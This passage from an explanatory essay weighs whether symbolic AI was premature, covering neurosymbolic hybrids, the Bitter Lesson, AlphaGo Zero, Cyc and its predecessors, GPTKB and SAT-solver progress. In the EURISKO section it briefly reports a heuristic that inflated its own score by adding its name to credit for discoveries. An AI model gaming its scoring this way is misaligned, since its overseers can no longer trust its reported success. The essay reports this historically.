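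Levesque was right that text would be the easy source of knowledge. But language models extracted that knowledge without a starter set of rules, and they store it in weights. Anyone who wants it as rules can now try asking a language model to write them. That may completely change how much work it takes to get the rules, but the network will already have extracted the knowledge from text, which Levesque wanted the symbolic program to do.

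Belle and Marcus prefer hybrids, in which neural networks supply the perception and language that the old programs lacked. Harnad suggested much the same in 1990, but neural networks were not good enough then, and now they are. Jiayuan Mao, an MIT-trained researcher, built a system in which a neural network recognises the objects in a picture, such as a red rubber ball, and a symbolic program answers questions about how they are arranged. Mao told Nature that a network alone needs 700,000 examples to reach 99 per cent accuracy on this task, while the hybrid needs a tenth as many and still reaches 92 per cent with only 7,000.

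Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, cites a similar result from a robot that moves blocks. Duggan, Lorang, Lu and Scheutz compared a hybrid with neural networks that go straight from camera images and instructions to movements. With three blocks, the hybrid succeeded on 95 per cent of attempts and the best of the networks on 34 per cent. With four blocks, a task new to the hybrid, it succeeded on 78 per cent of attempts and the networks on none. The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy.

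These advantages are real, but the experiments involve a few distinct objects in clear relations to one another, which classical methods always handled best. Winograd's program was already moving blocks around in the early 1970s. The experiments show that a network can now give a symbolic program the symbols it needs in such a setting, but they provide little evidence about settings where nobody can list the objects and relations in advance.

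In *Neurosymbolic AI*, Artur d'Avila Garcez (2025) proposes that networks supply the rules as well. Engineers would train a network for a while, extract rules that describe what it has learned, reason with those rules and correct them, and then train the result back into a smaller network before adding more data and repeating the cycle. For example, one network might learn from pictures which of two towers of blocks is taller, and another might learn which of two handwritten digits is larger. Both relations obey the same rule: if A exceeds B and B exceeds C, then A exceeds C. A program with this rule can reason correctly about towers of any height and numbers of any size, including ones far outside the training data.

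Garcez argues that it is time to scale this up. He admits that extracting the rules is the main bottleneck and may be impossible for a network as large as a language model. He hopes instead to extract them from small parts of a network during training. Until somebody does this at scale, the resource he needs is unavailable, so step 3 of the argument fails for his version.

In *AI beyond ChatGPT* (2025), Garcez describes symbolic AI as the field's first wave, deep learning as its second and neurosymbolic AI as its third, but he accepts that everything else must run on a foundation of neural networks. Belle and Marcus say hybrids are probably necessary but not sufficient. All three claim that McCarthy's programme contained an essential component of AI, not that it would have worked with better equipment. That claim is easier to defend, but it gives up most of the original plan.

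### The comparison with neural networks

Defenders of symbolic AI can argue that the field may be misjudging symbols now, as it once misjudged neural networks. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved strict limits on the simplest neural networks, and interest collapsed. It recovered in the 1980s and faded again in the 1990s, but neural networks have dominated AI since the breakthrough of 2012. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus complains that most neural-network research avoids symbols altogether, which he calls a "sociological fact" with no logical reason behind it. As an example, he cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who in 2015 compared symbols to the luminiferous aether, the substance that nineteenth-century physicists wrongly believed carried light.

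The comparison with neural networks does show that a method's unpopularity is weak evidence against it, and that a revived method need not be identical to the one people abandoned. Belle and Marcus credit the return of neural networks to new designs and training techniques as well as to graphics chips and huge datasets. The networks that won in 2012 were very different from Rosenblatt's perceptron, so it would be unfair to demand that a revived symbolic AI look like MYCIN.

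A more important objection is that symbolic researchers could buy the same computers as everyone else. Those computers became thousands of times faster between 1985 and 2012, but general-purpose symbolic reasoning did not take off as neural networks did. Symbolic AI may have lost money and talent to other fields, but for much of that period neural networks didn't attract them either.

Unlike rule bases, networks also improve automatically when trained with more data and computation, so a network a hundred times larger does not need a hundred times as many engineers. XCON, by contrast, got harder to change with every rule that DEC added.

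There is also a selection effect. Most abandoned ideas never come back, but people remember the ones that do. Many of the neural-network designs and learning rules of the 1980s, for example, have never worked on large problems.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. He thinks researchers keep making the mistake of building in knowledge because it always helps at first and is satisfying to do. Later it limits progress, and it tends to complicate programs in ways that make extra computation harder to use. Then computers get faster, and a simpler method overtakes theirs.

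He gave four cases. In chess, most researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game, but the program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Go followed the same course about twenty years later. In speech recognition, entrants to a 1970s competition sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA built in knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a sequence of unseen states and estimate from recordings how likely each state is to produce each sound. In computer vision, researchers designed programs to look for edges or to describe objects as assemblies of cylinders, but neural networks made these methods obsolete.

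Sutton's four cases all favor methods that learn, because results are easy to score and examples are plentiful. He offers no case from, say, medical diagnosis or law. But chess, speech and vision were central to AI's original ambitions, and it is hard to think of an equally important contest that hand-coded knowledge won.

The cleanest evidence comes from DeepMind, a Google-owned laboratory, because its researchers removed the human knowledge from their own program. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, first learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong players, then improved by playing against itself. In 2017 DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, which received the rules of Go but no human games and started by playing at random. After three days of self-play, it beat the 2016 version 100 games to none.

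Some of that margin came from a better network design. To isolate the effect of the human games, DeepMind trained a network of the new design on them. This network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, yet the self-taught program was beating it within a day of training. Imitating people had helped the human-trained network early on but limited how strong it could become, which fits Sutton's pattern. DeepMind then applied nearly the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. The resulting program, AlphaZero, beat the strongest existing programs at both and was slightly better than AlphaGo Zero at Go.

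### The price of human effort

The relative price of human labor and computing may explain why the pattern keeps recurring. Suppose that reaching a given level of performance takes a certain amount of work to fit a program to the world, and that either people or machines can do it. In the 1980s computing was so expensive that it was cheaper to pay people to write rules, and rule-based systems were among the best available. Since then the price of computing has fallen drastically, while specialists' time has become no cheaper.

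The difference grows as the task becomes more ambitious, because the world has so many rare complications. Suppose a program's error rate falls with the square root of the effort put into it. Cutting errors from 10 per cent to 1 per cent then takes a hundred times the work. A company with ten people writing rules would need a thousand, while one that leaves the work to computers could, if the price of computing halves every two years, wait about thirteen years and pay the same as before.

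If this is right, symbolic AI was a sensible method for 1985, neither wrong nor premature, but it has become less worthwhile every year since.

However, the calculation depends on who does the work, not on the form in which the result is stored. If AI systems can write and maintain rules cheaply, wages are no longer an objection, and the remaining question is whether the same amount of computation achieves more with rules or with weights. Sutton's essay is also compatible with rules written by machines. He wants programs that can make discoveries rather than programs that contain ours, and a program could record its discoveries as rules. He told Nature in 2025, in an article reprinted by Scientific American, that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake", but his objection is mostly to the manual crafting.

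### Search is a classical method

Sutton named learning and search as two kinds of method that keep improving as computation grows. Search was the central technique of classical symbolic AI. Deep Blue searched explicit board positions using a descendant of 1950s methods, and by Sutton's account learning played little part in its victory. Chess was therefore a contest between two kinds of symbolic AI, and Newell and Simon had favoured the less successful kind.

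Search mattered just as much in AlphaGo Zero. When choosing a move, the program builds a tree of possible continuations, using its network to decide which branches to explore and to judge who is ahead, so it doesn't have to examine most of Go's roughly 10¹⁷⁰ positions. When DeepMind had the network choose moves without the tree, the program's rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055 on the Elo scale, which players use to predict results from differences in rating. By the usual formula, the version without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Removing the human games from training, by contrast, did not weaken the program in the end.

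Garcez argues from examples like this that reasoning on a computer is essentially search, so the extra computation that recent language models use to answer hard questions is already a step towards neurosymbolic AI.

That supports only part of the classical programme. Newell and Simon thought that knowledge, more than the ability to generate possibilities, made search intelligent. AlphaGo Zero kept the search tree, but its network learned all of that knowledge for itself. DeepMind's later program MuZero did not use the rules of the game in its search. It searched within a model it had learned of how a game unfolds, and matched AlphaZero at Go. Go also has a short list of legal moves and an undisputed winner, unlike a problem such as working out why a customer is angry.

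Other critics doubt that modern AI has abandoned human knowledge. In *A Better Lesson*, a reply to Sutton, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that people had designed the networks behind the successes in vision. Those networks use convolution, which applies the same detectors to every part of an image, so a network that can detect a cat on the left can also detect one on the right. Engineers built this in because they already knew that objects stay the same when they move. Sutton's essay had already granted this example, listing convolution among the few notions that modern vision systems retain. But convolution encodes one fact that holds for nearly every image, whereas XCON needed 6,200 rules for one company's products. The lesson may be that human knowledge is worth building in when it is general and easy to state.

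### Where the computation goes

Jun Sun (2026), in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, thinks symbolic systems and neural networks differ mainly in where they spend computation. Any program draws conclusions from a simplified model of the world, which the program or its designer must first build. Classical symbolic systems had very simple models and spent their computation on reasoning. Modern networks spend most of theirs on building a rich model through training, which leaves less for explicit reasoning to do.

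Sun gives the example of a road junction, where a driver cannot track every vehicle and pedestrian, so a traffic light reduces the scene to red, yellow or green and the driver reasons from that. Driverless cars that constantly tracked their surroundings and exchanged information could decide directly whether it was safe to go. The light would still be useful, but only to the people who have to cross the road or regulate the cars. Sun likewise expects symbols in general to become less important inside AI systems and more important as a way for people to specify, check and govern what those systems do.

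Sun holds that symbols dominated early AI because memory and processors were too scarce for richer models. More computing power should therefore reduce the need for symbols, which is the opposite of what we would expect if symbolic AI had been premature. Sun's view also fits MYCIN's failure with cholera, since no amount of reasoning can recover a distinction that a model leaves out.

Sun gives no measurements, and Go is a counterexample to the strongest form of the idea. AlphaGo Zero has a complete description of the board position in memory, so reasoning has no missing information to make up for, yet the program was far weaker without search. Some reasoning works out the consequences of facts a program already has, as in many mathematical problems, and a richer model doesn't always make that unnecessary. Sun's account is more convincing for perception and everyday judgement, where the classical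 programs usually failed because their descriptions left too much out.

### What researchers believe

Arguments of this kind are hard to settle, and journalists and advocates often turn to a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025. Of the 475 respondents, 67 per cent gave a university as their main affiliation and 19 per cent a corporate research group (AAAI, 2025). About a fifth were students.

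In the most quoted result, 76 per cent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Doubting that scaling will be enough does not imply support for symbolic AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told reporters in early 2025 that merely scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI, according to Fortune (2025), but he has also called neurosymbolic approaches incompatible with the way neural networks learn.

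AAAI separately asked for the minimum percentage of symbolic AI techniques that human-level reasoning would require. Of those who answered, 61.8 per cent said at least 50, including 24.8 per cent who said 75 or more, and 38.2 per cent said 25 or less. Since nobody falls between 25 and 50, respondents were probably choosing from options 25 points apart, which would mean that 37 per cent chose exactly 50. That is also the natural choice for someone who doesn't know.

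Only slightly over 55 per cent of the participants, about 260 people, answered the questions on reasoning. The majority for symbols is therefore about 160 people, a third of the whole sample. Most of those who answered said that reasoning was relevant to their own research. Only 23.7 per cent thought that a process must use a formal system and a solver to count as reasoning.

It is also unclear what the percentage measures. Nearly all of AlphaGo Zero's computation goes into its neural network, but the program depends on its search tree, so a respondent could reasonably have called it 5 per cent symbolic or 50 per cent.

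This survey shows that many academics in early 2025 did not consider symbolic AI dead, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they are right. A poll of the same association in 1985 would probably have found little support for neural networks.

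## What did forty years of hand-written knowledge in Cyc show?

The Cyc project directly tested a strong version of the belief that AI needs symbols. In 1984, after two of his earlier programs had started brilliantly and then stalled, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began writing down common sense by hand in a formal language. His theory was that symbolic AI had roughly the right methods but far too little knowledge. He worked on the resulting system, Cyc, until he died in 2023.

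### AM and EURISKO

Lenat wrote the Automated Mathematician, or AM, for his PhD in 1976. According to Yuxi Liu's reconstruction in *Yuxi on the Wired* (2025), AM began with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics for finding new ones. It kept a list of tasks, scored each by how promising it seemed, and always did the highest-scoring one next. One heuristic was to try a looser version of any test that was rarely true.

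AM stored definitions as short Lisp programs, so it could make a new definition by editing an old one. A Lisp test for whether two lists are identical requires, roughly, that their first items match and that the remainders of the lists are identical too. If AM deletes the requirement about first items, the result tests whether two lists have the same length, which is close to the idea of number. If it deletes the requirement about the remainders, the result tests whether two lists start with the same item, which leads to no useful concept. AM reportedly reached the natural numbers, the primes and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, through edits like these.

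AM then went back to elementary arithmetic and stopped finding tasks worth doing. Lenat estimated that each good discovery drew on about two dozen heuristics and that each heuristic helped with about two dozen discoveries, so a few hundred heuristics would yield a few hundred discoveries. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown blamed the stall on AM's inability to discover new heuristics. They conceded that Lisp suits mathematics unusually well, so small edits to a Lisp program often produced something mathematically interesting. Some of AM's apparent creativity therefore came from Lisp, though it is hard to say how much because Lenat never published the code. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody ran the follow-up studies that would have explained why it worked and why it stopped.

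Lenat's *EURISKO* describes the next step, a program that could also revise its own heuristics. He designed a new language for writing them, because random edits to heuristics written in Lisp nearly always produced rubbish. EURISKO is famous for winning a 1981 tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction game in which players design war fleets on a fixed budget. Most entrants built about 20 large ships. EURISKO built 96, most of them slow, heavily armoured and loaded with small missiles. In each round of firing, EURISKO lost about 15 ships and its opponent about 5, so the opponent would run out of ships after four rounds and EURISKO after six. Most opponents worked this out and resigned. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982.

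The journalist George Johnson wrote that EURISKO found its design principles itself, with some help from its inventor. Lenat put the credit at 60 per cent his and 40 per cent EURISKO's. Every morning he went through the heuristics the program had created overnight and threw out the bad ones. One heuristic raised its score almost to the maximum by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program found something valuable. Another recommended deleting all machine-made heuristics, and was one of the first that the program deleted.

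EURISKO also stalled. Lenat thought people don't get stuck in this way because they know so much about everything else. A doctor, for example, can think about surrounding an infection as a general surrounds an army. He concluded that a program would need the same broad ordinary knowledge before it could keep learning by itself. This was a guess. The two stalled programs showed that a few hundred heuristics were too few, but they gave no evidence that common sense would fix the problem. Lenat had no small experiment that could test the idea, and he thought the only way to find out was to write the knowledge down.

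### How Cyc works

In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) described the system as an expert system covering all everyday objects and actions. It contains facts such as that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. Encyclopedias leave out such facts because anyone who can read one already knows them.

To find such knowledge, Cyc's staff took ordinary sentences and looked for what the writer had assumed. If a sentence describes somebody leading a horse into a barn while its head is still wet, a reader knows that "its" refers to the horse, so the staff would record that horses have heads and barns do not. They would then generalise as far as they safely could, to animals having heads, and add that a thing normally has only one head, that two animals don't share one, and that an animal keeps the same one for life. Gaps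 turned up constantly. Cyc once inferred that a melted bronze statue was still a statue, because it had a rule that bronze stays bronze when it melts but no rule that a statue has to keep its shape.

Cyc began with frames, but frames could not easily express "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", or a belief about somebody else's wishes. By the late 1980s the team had moved to CycL, a logical language that can also make statements about other statements. A CycL statement is a bracketed list with the relation first. An obituary, *Doug Lenat (1950-2023)* (2023), ends by recording his death in this form, with the relation dateOfDeath followed by his name and the date. "People love their children" needs variables, which begin with a question mark. Without the prefix that CycL puts on its constants, it reads roughly:

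`(implies (and (isa ?X Person) (parent ?X ?Y)) (loves ?X ?Y))`

In English: if X is a person and X is a parent of Y, then X loves Y.

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, show how a program can use this rule to work out whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. Cyc would represent the walk as an object with a performer and a type of action, so that anyone can later add where or when it happened without redefining anything. A daughter is a child, so the person loves her. Somebody who sees an event knows who did what, and a first step is a significant accomplishment. Learning that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy, and happy people smile. The program combines these steps by resolution to conclude that the person is smiling.

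The conclusion is very likely but not certain, because parents do not always love their children and happy people do not always smile. Cyc therefore treats nearly all its rules as true by default. At first the team attached certainty factors to them, as MYCIN's builders had, but dozens of people were inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, and the numbers became unmanageable. Cyc instead collects arguments for and against each answer and applies further rules to choose between them. For example, if Fred is Spanish, he probably speaks Spanish at home. But if he lives in the Basque city of Vitoria, where in Lenat and Marcus's example most people speak Basque at home, Cyc prefers the more specific argument that he speaks Basque.

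Contradictions between rules had made XCON hard to maintain, and Cyc is thousands of times larger. Cyc handles contradictions with microtheories, which are named contexts for statements that share the same assumptions. "You can usually see people's noses" belongs in a context with normal light, and "you cannot see anything" in a context of total darkness. Jedi exist in the Star Wars context but not in the real-world one. If a new statement contradicts an old one, a tool alerts the person entering it, who can often move the two into separate contexts. Statements have to agree only if they share a context or if one's context inherits from the other's. Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts by 2023. Liu cites a 2010 study in which even trained staff could take several minutes to choose the right context for a statement.

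Fast reasoning was harder to achieve. Brachman and Levesque had shown that a small increase in a language's expressiveness can make reasoning intractable, and CycL is far more expressive than the languages they studied. Lenat accepted that Cyc would miss some valid conclusions in return for an expressive language and usable speed. Cyc stores each statement once in CycL, for people, and again in formats suited to particular fast methods. To answer whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general prover would have to follow dozens of "located in" links, whereas one specialised reasoner works out all such chains in advance and looks up the result. Other reasoners balance chemical equations or solve quadratics. When Cyc receives a question, the most efficient reasoner that can make progress takes a step, and the process repeats until Cyc has an answer or runs out of time.

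Cyc had 20 specialized reasoners around 1990 and more than 1,100 by 2023. According to Lenat and Marcus, these often let it produce arguments a hundred steps long in seconds. Cyc also had a general theorem prover as a fallback for anything the specialized reasoners could not handle. Lenat admitted in a footnote that, over decades, more than a million consecutive queries to the prover had timed out. The team switched it off around 2013, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster.

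The result in that footnote may be the project's most informative. Decades of faster computers did not help the general prover, though the knowledge base also grew during that time. Cyc's engineers got reasoning methods the same way they got knowledge, by interviewing human experts. Whenever a new application ran too slowly, they showed its reasoning to experts, asked how the experts avoided such a long route, and often wrote another reasoner.

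### Forecasts and results

By Liu's count, Cyc took 2,000 person-years and $200 million. It had more than 30 million rules in January 2022, according to Guinness World Records' *Largest expert system*. These figures work out to about 15,000 rules per person-year, at nearly $7 per rule.

| Year | Lenat's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | The team would encode 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 1993, in about 150 person-years | The team turned to what encyclopedias leave out |
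| 1986 | At least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that | 30 million rules and 2,000 person-years |
| About 1990 | Cyc would contain enough knowledge by 1995 to learn more by reading | It had about a million hand-written statements in 1995 and was not learning by reading |
| 1995 | High hopes for reading and machine learning within ten years | In a 2006 test, about half of the sentences that software translated into CycL were correct |
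| 2001 | With help from the public, 100 million statements by 2007 | About 24 million in 2017 |

Lenat's 1986 estimate of the labour was nearly right, but Cyc ended up with sixty times as many rules as even his higher estimate, and the learning that was supposed to follow never happened. Liu estimates that the cost of each rule fell from about $5 before 2010 to about 70 cents after 2015. Existing knowledge may have made new knowledge easier to add, as Lenat had predicted. Cycorp, which took over the project in the mid-1990s, may also have been mostly entering clients' business rules by then, which somebody had already written down.

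A program needs common sense to understand English, and it needs to understand English to acquire common sense efficiently. Lenat proposed to break this circle by writing enough common sense by hand to get the program started. He called this "priming the pump" and estimated in 1995 that it would take about a million axioms. Cyc later reached thirty times that number. Because the threshold kept rising, no amount of hand-written knowledge could have shown the plan to be wrong, but it is fair to ask for some sign that knowledge acquisition had sped up by then.

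### Did Cyc fail?

Liu concludes that Cyc "has failed to reach intellectual maturity" and that there is no evidence of general intelligence. Liu says Cycorp's secrecy made matters worse, and it also makes Liu's conclusion harder to confirm. Cycorp published little, took most of its documentation offline around 2015 and withdrew OpenCyc, a free subset of the system, in 2017. Cyc never ran on public benchmarks. Even Marcus and his colleague Ernest Davis, who were sympathetic to the project, wrote in 2015 that an outsider could hardly tell what it had achieved.

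Cycorp also had paying customers and, according to Lenat, had stayed profitable for decades without debt. In 2016, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported that Lenat considered the system ready for commercial use. Cycorp's partners at the time included the Cleveland Clinic, where doctors could type a request for, say, patients with a particular kind of replacement valve, choose among Cyc's interpretations of it, and get an answer from the hospital's databases along with the reasoning behind it. Lenat later said that the project required adding 120,000 statements to Cyc's knowledge base, but that 95 per cent of the statements Cyc used to answer questions were there before the project.

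If that figure is right, it is the best evidence for the theory behind Cyc, because it would mean that a specialised application relied mostly on general knowledge written for no particular purpose. But the figure comes from Cyc's inventor, and a statement can be used in producing an answer without improving it. Nobody outside Cycorp has compared the system with a smaller one built only for heart surgery. Liu found that every known application of Cyc was something that ordinary expert-system and database companies also sell. Some former employees, writing anonymously online, suspected that clients were often paying for hand-built solutions to their particular problems.

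Cyc is unlikely to have secretly succeeded at learning by reading, because Cycorp would have had every commercial reason to show that off. So Cyc is strong evidence against Lenat's plan. It is weaker evidence against large-scale symbolic AI in general, since it was one design by one rather isolated team, and experiments with bigger teams mostly reduced total output. Wolfram (2023) calls Cyc a "magnificent experiment" in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*. He thinks it showed that capturing the world takes more than logic.

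In 1995 Lenat asked whether Cyc was necessary, and answered that nobody knew and that experience would settle it. *A Community driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, which proposes a successor to Cyc, treats the question as still open thirty years later. But some of Lenat's own examples have turned out not to require Cyc. He argued that a machine could not work out who "they" are in "the police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence" without knowledge like Cyc's, and that statistics would not help. Language models now routinely resolve such pronouns, and they learned to do it from text.

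### Joining Cyc to language models

By 2023 Lenat had come to favor combining Cyc with language models. He and Marcus argued that language models produce plausible answers they cannot justify, while Cyc can justify every step but is worse at English, slower, and often short of knowledge. They proposed that Cyc could check a model's claims and reject false ones, or derive new conclusions from a conversation and pass them back to the model. Cyc could also generate training data consisting of billions of truths too obvious for anyone to write down, such as that people believe cats can breathe.

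A language model could translate English into CycL, the step that had blocked the original plan. When the Cyc team asked GPT-3 to translate a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date, the result looked nearly correct at first. But it had the date touching the object, several relations had the wrong names or arguments, and nothing stood for "you". Lenat and Marcus still thought such translations might be useful, because repairing a garbled one might be easier for Cyc than making one from scratch. Each repaired sentence could then become a training example for the model.

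These were proposals, and Lenat died a month after the paper appeared. One earlier project suggests how the combination might work. Cycorp and the Cleveland Clinic had statistical correlations between patients' mutations and their diseases, most of them noise. Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain each correlation, for instance from a mutation through a protein and several reactions to early osteoporosis. Such a chain usually implied something else that should be true of the patient, such as slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could look up. Explaining a known correlation was also much faster than generating causal chains blindly, because the search had a fixed start and end.

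After Lenat's death, Marcus wrote in *Doug Lenat 1950-2023* that nobody would use Cyc as a drop-in replacement for language models, but that getting machines to represent and reason about common sense "still must be done". The proposals also reversed Lenat's 1984 plan, in which hand-written common sense would make reading possible. They start with reading, done by a neural network that was given no axioms.

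### Would cheap knowledge have changed the result?

*Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) introduced GPTKB, a method for extracting a knowledge base from a language model for less than the price of a used car. It stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Vannevar Bush, born in, Everett). The program starts with one subject, prompts the model for triples about it, and then repeats the process for each named thing among the objects. Afterwards it tries to merge duplicate names.

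The first run started from Vannevar Bush, an American engineer, and stopped after ten rounds. According to *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025), it produced 101 million triples about 2.9 million things from OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini in 27 hours for $3,500. Each triple therefore cost almost 200,000 times less than a Cyc statement. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) got 100 million triples from the stronger GPT-4.1 for $14,000. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) is smaller, with 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million things, because it identifies duplicates as it is built.

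The triples are cheap to produce but not necessarily accurate. *GPTKB Studio* (2026), the newest tool in the series, does not guarantee that its triples are correct. It deliberately includes a model's false beliefs so that people can study what the model has learned, and anyone who needs the truth has to check against outside evidence. Errors matter more once a program reasons with the triples. If 95 per cent of them were right, a conclusion that depended on five would have all five right only about 77 per cent of the time. At one minute per triple, checking the first GPTKB would take more than 800 person-years, or about 40 per cent of all the labour that went into Cyc.

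Consistency is a further problem. The wording of the prompt affects what a model returns, and the first GPTKB came from a single run in English with one starting point, so we can't tell from its size how much a second run would differ. It also had 567,000 different relations, and GPTKB 2.0 still has 207,600. Some of these are probably different names for the same relation. If "born in" and "place of birth" were separate relations, for example, a rule that used one would miss every fact filed under the other unless a person or program had matched them.

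Even a perfectly accurate GPTKB would hold a different kind of knowledge from Cyc. Cyc's designers left most particular facts, such as birthplaces, to databases and the internet, and spent their effort on general rules. A simple triple has no variables, so it cannot state that all people love their children. One good rule can also replace many facts. Cyc's team wanted the system to know which kinds of living thing are distinct, for example that a moose is not a mouse. Stating this pair by pair for the 10,000 most common kinds would have taken on the order of a hundred million statements. Instead they imported the standard biological classification and added one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one contains the other. A language model can list millions of facts, but Cyc needed rules like this one and a reliable way to tell when they fail.

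If Lenat had been able to buy accurate rules for almost nothing in 1995, Cyc would have grown much faster, and the company would have depended less on contracts that pulled it away from common sense. But Cyc would still have been unable to read English well, and its general prover, with more rules to search, would still have timed out. A modern language model would help with the reading, and coding agents could perhaps write the specialised reasoners. But, as with Levesque's proposal, the model would already have learned most of the knowledge from text. Cyc would keep the advantage that people could inspect its rules and trace its conclusions, which matters a good deal to a hospital or a bank but is much less than Lenat wanted to achieve.

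## How far have the old methods come on their own, with modern computers?

Cyc's general theorem prover gained nothing from decades of faster computers, but its task was unusually hard because Cyc's language, CycL, can express almost anything. Other researchers kept to much narrower languages, in which someone must first state the problem exactly. Their programs have improved enormously, and many contain no neural network.

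### Satisfiability

A satisfiability (SAT) problem is a set of conditions on statements that can be true or false. Solving it means choosing values that meet every condition or proving that no such choice exists. Each condition, called a *clause*, is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold. Much reasoning can be turned into SAT problems, because a conclusion follows from a set of facts if no choice of values satisfies both the facts and the denial of the conclusion.

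In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin proved that SAT is NP-complete. A method that solved every SAT problem quickly would therefore solve thousands of other hard problems quickly too. For a long time SAT was the standard example of a problem to avoid.

An invented example shows how solvers cope. Somebody is planning a dinner under four conditions:

1. Ann does not come, or Bob comes. (Ann will not come without Bob.)
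2. The dinner is not on Friday, or Bob does not come, or Carol comes. (On Fridays Bob needs a lift from Carol.)
3. Bob does not come, or Carol does not come. (There is only one chair left.)
4. Quinn comes, or Rosa comes.

Martin Davis, George Logemann and Donald Loveland published the basic method in 1962. It is called DPLL, after them and Hilary Putnam, who had worked with Davis on an earlier version. The program guesses whether one statement is true or false and works out what follows. If all but one of the alternatives in a clause are false, the remaining one must be true. When nothing more follows, the program guesses again. When every alternative in a clause is false, the program returns to its latest guess and tries the opposite.

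Suppose DPLL guesses that the dinner is on Friday, then that Quinn comes, then that Ann comes. Clause 1 forces Bob to come, and clause 2 forces Carol to come, which breaks clause 3. DPLL reverses its guess about Ann and continues. But Bob cannot come on a Friday whether or not Ann comes. DPLL keeps no record of that, so if it later guesses that Bob comes, it will run into the same conflict again. With twenty unrelated guests in place of Quinn, it could in the worst case repeat the mistake for each of the roughly one million combinations of those guests coming or not.

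Conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL, which appeared in the late 1990s, makes the program work out why it failed. Clause 3 broke because Bob and Carol were both coming, and Carol was coming because of clause 2. The solver combines clauses 2 and 3 by resolution, the step Robinson introduced in 1965, which removes Carol and leaves a new clause:

5. The dinner is not on Friday, or Bob does not come.

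The solver adds clause 5 to its list. It then jumps straight back to the guess about Friday and drops the guess about Quinn, which had nothing to do with the conflict. Clause 5 now rules Bob out, and clause 1 rules Ann out. The solver guesses again that Quinn comes, and every condition holds.

Clause 5 was already implied by the others, but the solver can now use it to avoid every later dead end of the same type. On a hard problem a solver may learn millions of clauses, and it regularly deletes those that seem useless. Other improvements made each step faster. A clause cannot force anything while two of its alternatives are open, so the solver watches only two alternatives in each clause and ignores the rest until one of those two becomes false. It also favors statements involved in recent conflicts when guessing. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Hecher, Fichte and colleagues, 2023) dates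 the breakthrough to around the millennium and says it advanced practical solving by orders of magnitude.

### Old solvers on new computers

Computers also became much faster over the same period, so it is not obvious how much of the improvement came from better algorithms. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) tested this by running three solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a computer from 2019, and three solvers from 2016 to 2019 on a Pentium III from 1999. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems from earlier solver competitions. Much of the work was recovering old software, since many old programs would no longer run and the source code of siege, one of the three older solvers, seems to be lost.

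For comparison they also ran each group on the computer of its own time. The table gives the average number of problems solved.

| | Computer from 1999 | Computer from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996 to 2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016 to 2019 | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old computer beat old solvers on the new one by 94 problems to 80. The two groups tie at 124 if a problem counts whenever any of a group's three solvers solved it. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

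The combined effect of new hardware and new algorithms, shown in the bottom right corner of the table, matters more for the idea of a revival. Twenty years of progress in hardware alone raised the number of problems solved by 27, and in algorithms alone by 41, but the two together raised it by 138. This is partly because programmers tune solvers to the computers of their day. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 competition, solved 195 problems on the new computer but only 77 on the old one, where both of its modern rivals solved more.

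They also ran solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style to represent successive generations. His plain DPLL solver, essentially the 1962 method, solved 6 problems on the 1999 computer and 4 on the 2019 one. His CDCL solver solved 31 and 98. Two decades of faster hardware therefore did not help the original method on these problems, as the arithmetic of combinatorial explosion suggests. DPLL's total rose from 4 to 45 when a separate program simplified the problems beforehand, but that is another algorithmic improvement.

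The comparison left out some recent competition problems because they were too large for the old computer. It also left out solvers that use many processors at once, so it probably understates what new hardware can do. Its 200 problems came from one collection and may not represent the rest. Still, it is an unusually clean test of old methods on new hardware, and the old methods gained little from the hardware without new ideas. Those ideas were entirely symbolic, which gives some support to the view that symbolic AI was premature.

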